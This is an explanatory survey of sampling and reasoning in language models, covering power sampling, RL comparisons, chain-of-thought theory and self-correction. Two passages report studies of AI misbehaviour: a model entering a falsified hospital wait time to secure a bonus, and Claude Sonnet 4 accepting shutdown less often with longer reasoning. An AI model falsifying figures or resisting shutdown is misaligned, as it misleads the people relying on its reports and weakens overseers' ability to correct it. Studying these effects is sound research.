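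Lowering the temperature to 1/α only approximates the power distribution, although Karan and Du say that people commonly take the two to be the same. With α = 2 in the example, the power distribution squares each output's probability and then adds up the results for outputs that share a first token. This gives a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 to a and 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12 to b. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares each first token's total probability, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 to a and 0.60² = 0.36 to b. The power distribution therefore favors a, while the low temperature favors b even more strongly than the unaltered model does.

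| | Unaltered | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 | Temperature 0.25 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab ("yes") | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| ba, bb and bc together ("no") | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Karan and Du argue that the power distribution is better suited to reasoning than low-temperature sampling. A token can be likely because many continuations of middling probability follow it, and choosing it may commit the model to a poor line of reasoning. The power distribution gives more weight to a token that leads to a few very probable continuations.

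If "no" is the correct answer in the table's example, raising the power from 1 to 4 cuts the chance of a correct reply from 0.60 to 0.16. The method can help only if, on real problems, the more probable outputs are also more often correct.

### Sampling by repeated revision

A program can't draw from the power distribution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible outputs. It can easily compare two particular outputs, however, since the sum is the same for both and cancels. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only such comparisons. Their sampler works as follows, with α set to 4:

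1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. The model keeps everything before that position and rewrites the rest, up to the end of the current block.
4. The program compares the old and new versions and decides at random, with a probability that depends on the comparison, whether to accept the new one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
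5. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats, until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

If y is the current version and y′ the proposed one, the probability of accepting y′ is

min(1, [p(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]),

where q(y′ | y) is the chance that a rewrite of y would produce y′. The q terms correct for the fact that rewriting produces some versions more readily than others.

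Suppose the current output in the example is ba, α is 2, and the model rewrites both tokens using its unaltered probabilities. If the rewrite gives ab, its power term is 0.16, compared with 0.04 for ba, a ratio of 4. But rewriting produces ab twice as often as ba, so the correction halves the ratio to 2, and the program always accepts the change. For the move back from ab to ba, the ratio is 1/2, so the program accepts half the time. In a long run, the current output would be ab in 57 per cent of steps, as the power distribution requires.

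That guarantee holds only in the long run, and ten attempts per block may be far too few for texts of hundreds of tokens. The procedure also takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du calculate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens for their average mathematics answer, which had 679 tokens.

### Results against reinforcement learning

The sampler needs no training, correct answers or verifier, so Karan and Du compared it with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that needs all three. They trained the same models with GRPO on competition mathematics problems and tested all versions on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The scores are the percentages of questions answered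 correctly, with one answer per question.

| Model | Test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
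| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. Its outputs were also more varied. When each method could take several attempts at each MATH500 problem, power sampling solved more of them than GRPO.

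Much of the gain over ordinary sampling comes from low temperature, which takes no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the temperature adds 19.4 of the 25.2 points and power sampling adds the other 5.8. The widest margin over GRPO is almost 60 points, for Phi on HumanEval, partly because training on mathematics made that model worse at programming.

The programming scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran the same Phi model on HumanEval and got 51.8 per cent at temperature 1, where Karan and Du got 21.3 per cent. In the *Power-SMC* tests, Karan and Du's sampler scored 62.8 per cent, below the 65.9 per cent from low temperature alone.

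### A harder test

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried power sampling on harder problems, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They used Karan and Du's power of 4 and ten revisions per block, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens. Their baseline used a temperature of 0.6 with top-p truncation, which made it stronger than ordinary sampling at temperature 1. They also trained each base model with GRPO for comparison.

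| Base model | Test | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH500, power sampling still helped a little, by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain over sampling at temperature 0.6 and did not meaningfully beat greedy decoding. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. For the 4B model, the gap between power sampling and GRPO is too large to dismiss for that reason.

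Power sampling also made some of the longer outputs worse. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. A likely reason is that power sampling favours probable text and so tends to keep the self-reinforcing loops described earlier.

An earlier follow-up by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported a more favorable result. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 3.2 per cent of AIME 2026 problems at temperature 1 and 6.4 per cent at 0.25. Karan and Du's sampler raised this to 9.5 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues' improved version reached 10.3. Averaging over 64 runs makes the gain more credible, but it is still about one extra problem in 30. The two studies used different years, token limits and baselines, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Neither found gains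 on AIME close to the 20 points or more that Karan and Du reported over ordinary sampling on MATH500.

### Faster samplers

Several groups made power sampling faster in 2026. Some used the fact that the power distribution's next-token weights are the low-temperature weights multiplied by a factor that depends on the possible continuations. In the example with α = 2, the second token is certain after a, so the factor for a is 1² = 1. After b, three tokens are equally likely, so the factor for b is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.16 and 0.36 by these factors gives the power weights of 0.16 and 0.12.

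*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates this factor by having the model write trial continuations before it chooses. Its sampler takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding but is up to ten times faster than Karan and Du's.

Azizi and colleagues avoid trial continuations. Their program writes 64 candidates in parallel at low temperature and gives each one a weight, which drops whenever the candidate's next token is uncertain. In the example, candidates that begin with a would end up with three times the weight of those that begin with b. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the program copies them and discards those with little weight. On four tests the method took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as standard decoding, compared with 10 to 43 times for Karan and Du's sampler, and its accuracy was usually as good or slightly better.

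Two other groups kept the revision method but chose more carefully where to revise. A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so the rewrite changes little. Zhou and colleagues cut the text where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. When they rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each such point, 63 per cent of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47 per cent for cuts at points with little or no rise. On Qwen2.5-7B, cutting where uncertainty rises increased MATH500 accuracy from 67.4 to 71.9 per cent.

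In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip revision for any block in which the model was nearly certain of every token, as it was in more than half of the blocks in HumanEval answers. Their sampler ran up to 12.6 times faster than Karan and Du's in the same software, and it matched or beat the other published methods in five of nine comparisons.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

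Given unlimited time, all these methods would sample exactly from the power distribution, or very close to it. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that they don't come near it at practical budgets. In one run of Azizi and colleagues' method, about eight of the 64 candidates held most of the weight within 64 tokens. By the end, the surviving candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. Karan and Du's sampler came to accept rewrites almost purely because they were more probable, and then stopped exploring.

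Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method. They sampled several candidates at low temperature and, at regular intervals, replaced the less probable ones with copies of the most probable. This recovered most of the gains. They also trained a model to match the power distribution directly, and it matched much more closely than the samplers did. If the power distribution itself were responsible for the gains, this model should have done best. But its gains over low temperature were noisy and appeared only with some models and tasks.

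Azizi and colleagues, however, found that their sampler beat a simple selection method in all six comparisons. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5 per cent, while choosing the most probable of 64 finished answers scored 67.0. The method of Zhou and colleagues also beat selection among finished answers in 11 of 12 comparisons with similar token budgets. These results are consistent with those of Talwar and colleagues if the benefit comes from discarding improbable text while the answer is still being written, since their simple method does this and the selection methods in the other two papers do not. Sampling accurately from the power distribution seems to matter much less.

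### More correct outputs, worse answers

The toy example also shows how power sampling can harm the choice of a final answer. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied programs that draw several outputs and take the most common answer. When they replaced ordinary sampling with power sampling, scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points.

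In a representative case, power sampling made correct outputs more frequent on average, but it increased the frequency of the most common wrong answer even more, at the expense of less common wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer starts at 40 per cent, one wrong answer at 35 per cent, and several other wrong answers share the remaining 25 per cent. If power sampling raises the first two to 45 and 50 per cent, a single draw is more likely to be correct than before, but the most common answer is now wrong. This can happen when the correct answer has many moderately probable derivations and the wrong one has a single very probable derivation.

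Yang and colleagues found a second problem in using the same power for every question. The power's effect depends on how much the outputs differ in probability. If one output is twice as probable as another, a power of 4 makes it 16 times as probable. If it is 100 times as probable, the ratio becomes 100 million. The same power can therefore barely change the outputs for one question and leave almost no variety in those for another. To fix this, they rank each question's outputs by probability and limit the extra weight that the top ones receive.

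### Does reinforcement learning sharpen or add?

Karan and Du's work is part of a wider dispute over what reinforcement learning does to a language model. One view is that it mainly sharpens the model, so that it more often produces solutions the base model could already find. Yang Yue and colleagues supported this view in 2025 by showing that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.3 per cent and the trained version solved 19.8 per cent. With 256 attempts, they solved 61.6 and 61.4 per cent respectively.

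The power distribution makes "sharpening" a testable claim. In the formula given earlier, reward training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r / β), where r is the reward. Talwar and colleagues show that a reward of β(α − 1) log p(y) would produce exactly the power distribution. A model would therefore become sharper in this sense if training rewarded it for writing text to which it already assigned high probability.

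Real training of this kind rewards correct answers, however improbable. If "no" is correct in the example and earns one point, with β equal to 1, its share rises from 0.60 to 0.80, whereas raising the probabilities to any power above 1 would lower it. Reinforcement learning can therefore make existing solutions more frequent without acting like a power distribution. Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this distinction. On MATH500, power sampling achieved only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from training, and on AIME it achieved no consistent share.

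Part of the gain from training comes from how a reply begins. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an opening built around the word "Okay" raises the MATH500 accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42 to 78 per cent. Reinforcement learning makes such openings more frequent, and supplying them to the base model recovers much of the benefit of training. The word itself is arbitrary, since "Chicken" also became an effective opening when the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data. These results are strong evidence that the base model could already reason but didn't often start in the right way.

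On harder problems, the opening word explains less of the gain from training. When Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin with "Alright", as its trained version does, its AIME score rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the trained version. They then had the base model write the text, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' top choices differed. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and this hybrid scored 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

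They ran two checks on what those tokens contribute. When they used the base model's top choice at the same positions, after the same opening, the score was only 14.7 per cent, so most of the further benefit came from the trained model's choices. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered the score to 4.5 per cent. Most of the borrowed tokens in the successful solutions they examined were ordinary words, and no simple rule they tried reproduced them.

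These results favor the view that training adds decisions, but each decision may be a modest change. A token that is not the base model's top choice can still have a fair probability. Suppose a solution depends on ten such tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.3. It would sample all ten together only about six times in a million. Power sampling would not help, because it favors the more probable alternatives. Since the base model could plausibly produce each step but would almost never produce the complete solution, whether training "added" the solution depends partly on how the word is defined.

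With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent, about six percentage points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not prove that training creates solutions the base model could never reach, because the base model might find them with more attempts. Their models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and had at most 500 steps of training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve.

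## How reasoning before answering changes the output

A language model that answers immediately bases its answer only on the question. If it writes a chain of thought first, the answer also depends on those intermediate steps. They can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, even though the model's parameters and temperature stay the same.

### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the context through a fixed stack of layers to predict each token. A layer can combine information from many positions at once, but the layers run in sequence, so a model with 60 layers gets at most 60 rounds of combining before it produces a token, even if the prompt is long. The model gets more rounds by writing tokens, because each token carries a result from the top of the stack back to the first layer.

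Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, lists hundreds of swaps and asks for the final order. A model that answers immediately can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes fewer rounds of computation than applying the swaps one at a time. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the model's number of layers is fixed. If the model instead writes down the order after every swap, it can work out each new line from only the previous line and the next swap.

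Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of task, along with repeated squaring and the evaluation of logic circuits. The models needed many layers or failed without a chain of thought, but succeeded with one at any depth above a small minimum. Even a shallow model had little trouble with modular addition, which can be computed in parallel.

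Theorists have worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of reasoning steps. The table follows *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and uses n for the length of the input.

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input |
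| About log n | At most slightly more, namely problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Among others, every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup puzzle is a finite-state problem, because five cups have only 120 possible orders. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is another standard example of a task that a transformer can't do if it answers at once, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues this from the same theory. Both impossibility claims depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

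More steps keep helping, at least in principle. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(r(n)) for the yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in roughly r(n) steps. They prove that for any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε above zero,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)),

where the symbol means that the first set lies inside the second and is smaller. Some problems are therefore solvable in n^1.01 steps but not in n. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines already implied a much cruder gap, between r(n) and r(n)⁹ steps. Le and colleagues narrow it by padding inputs with filler symbols. Padding makes an input longer without making the problem harder, so the same number of steps counts as a smaller budget relative to the input's length.

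These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters and somewhat idealised arithmetic. They don't show that training finds such parameters, or that a real model will write the right steps.

### The sum over reasoning texts

A reasoned answer takes two draws. As *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out the process, the model first samples a reasoning text given the question, then samples an answer given the question and that text. The chance of a particular answer is therefore an average over everything the model might have written first:

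p(answer | question) = sum over reasoning texts of p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning).

In the running example, when a model must answer immediately whether 3,599 is prime, it outputs "Yes" with probability 0.55, "No" with 0.33 and "Perhaps" with 0.12. Suppose that when the same model reasons first, its outputs fall into three groups with the invented probabilities below.

| Reasoning text | Chance of this text | Then "Yes" | Then "No" | Then "Perhaps" |
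|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that 3,599 = 60² − 1 = 59 × 61 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, finds no divisor and stops | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Claims wrongly that 7 divides 3,599 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The chance of "No" is 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.67. The chance of "Yes" is 0.29, and the chance of "Perhaps" is 0.04. With the same parameters, the model's most likely answer is "Yes" when it answers directly and "No" when it reasons first. About a fifth of the correct answers come from the false claim about 7, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

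The reasoned answer is still one draw. Nearly a third of users would receive "Yes", and two users who asked separately would get different replies 46 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for direct answers. The probability of the final word can also mislead. Once the model has written 59 × 61, "No" has a probability of 0.98, but that figure applies only to runs in which the model found the factors. To estimate the 0.67, a researcher has to sample the reasoning again as well as the last word. (Whether the written steps really produce the answer, or only accompany it, is a separate issue that the formula doesn't settle.)

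### From a prompt to an effort setting

The method began as a way of writing prompts. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples before a question so that the model would continue in the same style. *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the first example, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6. Also in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that a model would often write such steps without examples if the prompt included "Let's think step by step". The phrase raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Worked examples generally did better. They helped even when their steps contained mistakes, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the form of a chain of thought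 matters as well as its content.

Developers then trained models to reason without such a prompt. Arthur describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on whether the final answer to a problem is correct. After this training, a model writes a long chain of thought by default. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made these reasoning models widely known. Researchers still dispute whether the training teaches models new solutions or mostly makes them more likely to produce ones they could already find.

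Many later models let users turn reasoning on or off, or choose how much the model does. These controls differ so much between companies that settings with similar names are hard to compare. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave the same short prompts to five models at light reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply, GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 3 Flash 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 912 and Qwen3.5-397B 2,639. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest setting minimized reasoning but didn't turn it off.

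Users can no longer turn reasoning off in some recent models. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, thinking, the company's term for the chain of thought, is always on, and trying to disable it returns an error. Users could disable it in Claude Opus 5 at effort levels up to "high". In Opus 5.5, they instead choose an effort level from "low" to "max". The default is "medium", down from "high" in Opus 5, but the newer model tends to think more per turn at the same level. The same request can therefore produce different amounts of reasoning on the two models.

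By default, the developer interface for Opus 5.5 returns the thinking with its text left empty, so someone who asks the model a question sees the answer but not the particular reasoning that came before it. Researchers can compare low effort with high effort on this model, but they can't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

### Mathematics and code

Reasoning helps most on problems that take many steps. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for its largest model, Qwen3-235B, using the same parameters with the reasoning mode off and on.

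| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.2 | 98.0 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 24.7 | 81.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 35.3 | 70.7 |

These are the developer's own results, but gaps of 35 and 57 points are far too large to be explained by the choice of settings. The gaps may understate how much intermediate text helps, because a model with reasoning mode off can still write out its working in the visible reply. The scores in the left-hand column may therefore also benefit from intermediate text.

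Asking a model to reason adds little on math problems once training has made it reason by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested four reasoning models with and without the words "think step-by-step" and found no benefit on MATH, a set of competition problems. The phrase still brought small gains on factual questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, improved by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia and search questions. A plausible reason is that developers had rewarded these models much more for reasoning well about mathematics than about facts.

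### Recalling facts

Reasoning can also help models recall facts, though it is less obvious why, since a model can't work out who the tenth king of Nepal was if it didn't learn this in training. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found consistent gains from turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The study used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and drew up to 100 answers to each question with reasoning on and up to 100 with it off.

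The gap in pass@k (the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts) between answering with and without reasoning persisted and often widened as k grew. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, the gap should have narrowed. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Complicated questions didn't benefit more than simple ones, though the set contained fewer than a hundred questions that needed several steps.

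Part of the gain doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Inserting the sentence only once helped less, so the length itself mattered. Because the filler is inserted, it doesn't carry results back to the first layer and can't supply the extra sequential steps described by the theory. It can only give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel.

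Meaningless filler text never fully matched real reasoning, and the rest of the gain came largely from related facts. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. In the Nepal example, the model gave a wrong name when it answered directly, named the 7th king when given filler, and correctly named the 10th when given the names of the first nine. Across both sets of questions, lists of facts worked much better than filler of similar length.

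*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored from facts that it has not, and similarly concludes that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. A model might also derive an unstored fact from others it knows, for instance guessing that the Boardwalk hosted early Oasis concerts because the band formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. If such inference explained the benefit, reasoning should help with stored and unstored facts alike.

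Recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each reasoning text with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of the texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions explain some of this difference, because they lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

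### Moral and safety-relevant choices

Turning reasoning on changes few verdicts on moral questions. Madur had five models judge 100 scenarios, including trolley problems and dilemmas about policing and pandemic triage. Each model judged every scenario three times with reasoning off or minimal and three times with it on. The majority verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. Some of these changes are probably chance, since the three verdicts under a single setting disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The ethical theory that a model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

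Madur also looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed. Reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

Reasoning can also move one part of a moral judgment towards human opinion and another part away from it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. They tested seven of their twelve models with and without reasoning. In most model families, reasoning led the models to rate this patient as more responsible, which brought their ratings closer to those of human participants. But most people in the original human study gave the kidney to the less culpable patient,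 while the models usually preferred to choose at random. Reasoning strengthened that preference if it had any effect.

Larger effects appear when the model has to act under pressure. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses scenarios written by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 in which breaking a rule brings an advantage. In one, a hospital clerk has to report the average emergency-room wait, and a bonus that pays for three jobs depends on a figure below 30 minutes. The true average is 38. When asked what the clerk should do, OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the honest figure. When the prompt put the model in the clerk's place and asked for only a letter, it chose to enter 29 in 20 of 32 samples.

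Reblitz-Richardson then compared two uses of up to 512 tokens before the choice: reasoning about what was at stake and restating the situation in detail. The restatement controls for the extra length. Reasoning lowered the average probability of the rule-breaking option by 0.350 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.077 in OLMo-3. Comparing the models on these figures is unfair because Llama finished its reasoning within the limit in 90 per cent of runs and OLMo in only 8 per cent. Adding one sentence to OLMo's restatement to name the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect of reasoning.

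A second experiment suggests that reasoning strengthened the influence of the stated rule, and so reduced harm only where following the rule did. In a new set of scenarios, following a written approval rule allowed harm to an absent third party, and openly breaking it would have prevented the harm. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule. In Llama, the effect was about a seventh as large as in the first experiment, and the choice shifted towards contacting the approver, which followed the rule but came too late to prevent the loss.

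### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that the model never repairs, a 20-step argument is sound 82 per cent of the time and a 200-step one 13 per cent. Extra text can also draw the model's attention to the wrong parts of a question.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such failures. The simplest prompts contain the sentence "You have an apple and an orange", irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code, and a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In the controlled tests, they varied the amount of reasoning by setting a budget in the prompt. In the natural tests, they sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer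 ones.

| Task | Model | Tests | Short or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Both | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

The controlled tests are better evidence that length causes errors, since a response in the natural tests may be long because the model has already gone wrong. DeepSeek-R1's 40-point drop appeared only in the natural tests. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both, so at least for that model, longer reasoning itself seems to cause errors. But on the task with irrelevant code, a larger reasoning budget improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3.

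The reasoning texts suggest how the errors arise. Models often reached the simple answer partway through, then returned to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. Familiar wording could also cause errors. One prompt imitated the birthday paradox, mentioning "a room of n people" and a 50.7 per cent chance of a shared birthday, but the question was only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the paradox and applied its mathematics. Adding more distractors raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

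The shift was more gradual in a task with real data, where models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Daily study hours are by far the best predictor in this data. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. Giving the model a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

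Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose weaknesses, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The models date from 2025, and later ones may well ignore the same distractors. But the problem also appears outside trick puzzles. In *Thinking to Recall*, repeated filler improved recall on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,048 tokens, and longer filler reduced the benefit. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about sound, reports that longer reasoning made accuracy collapse in an untrained model and brought no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning improved accuracy, but the best length was still only 35 to 40 tokens.

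More reasoning can also change a model's answers about itself. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off in favor of a better assistant. As the reasoning budget rose, the share of answers that accepted this fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3, and stayed at 71 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers singled out this question because it showed the clearest trend among 15 safety-related tasks, most of which showed little or none. The result is therefore weak evidence of a general effect, but it shows that the result of a safety test can change with reasoning length.

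### Asking a model to check its own answer

Revision adds another round of text after an answer exists. The effect on accuracy depends on two rates. If a share a of first answers is correct, revision spoils a share h of those, and it repairs a share f of the wrong ones, then

accuracy after revision = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose revision repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of correct ones. A model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy rises to 60, while one that starts at 90 per cent falls to 84. The more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to spoil, so revision helps it only if wrong answers are repaired at more than nine times the rate at which correct ones are spoiled.

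Huang, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes and answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed on the same test, but on multiple-choice questions about common sense it dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round. Being asked to look for mistakes seems to have led the models to find them even in correct answers.

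The instruction to check contains no information about whether the first answer was right, but it is new text, so it shifts the probabilities. In the prime-number example, "Are you sure?" may make the model more likely to change its answer because people tend to ask that in conversation when something is wrong. A model that switches from "Yes" to "No" as often as from "No" to "Yes" has changed its answers without correcting them.

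A model can catch some of its own errors because some claims are easier to check than to find. For example, one multiplication is enough to refute the claim that 7 divides 3,599, since 7 × 514 is 3,598, or to confirm that 59 × 61 equals 3,599. But if the model tries six divisors and concludes that 3,599 is prime, every division can be correct. To catch that error, the model has to check whether it tried enough divisors.

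### Test results and training to revise

Outside information helps mainly by showing which answers need changing. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues let the program compare each answer with the known solution and stop revising as soon as it was correct. Revision could therefore not spoil a correct answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Users don't have the solutions in ordinary use, so the gain shows the value of reliable feedback rather than the model's ability to correct itself unaided.

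Programming offers a realistic signal of this kind because software can run the code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models the results of unit tests and asked them to repair their programs. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points. On a task with no tests, where a model could only explain its own code to itself, the gain was 2 to 3 points. A failed test also helps locate the error, unlike a simple request to check the code. However, a program that passes weak tests may still be wrong.

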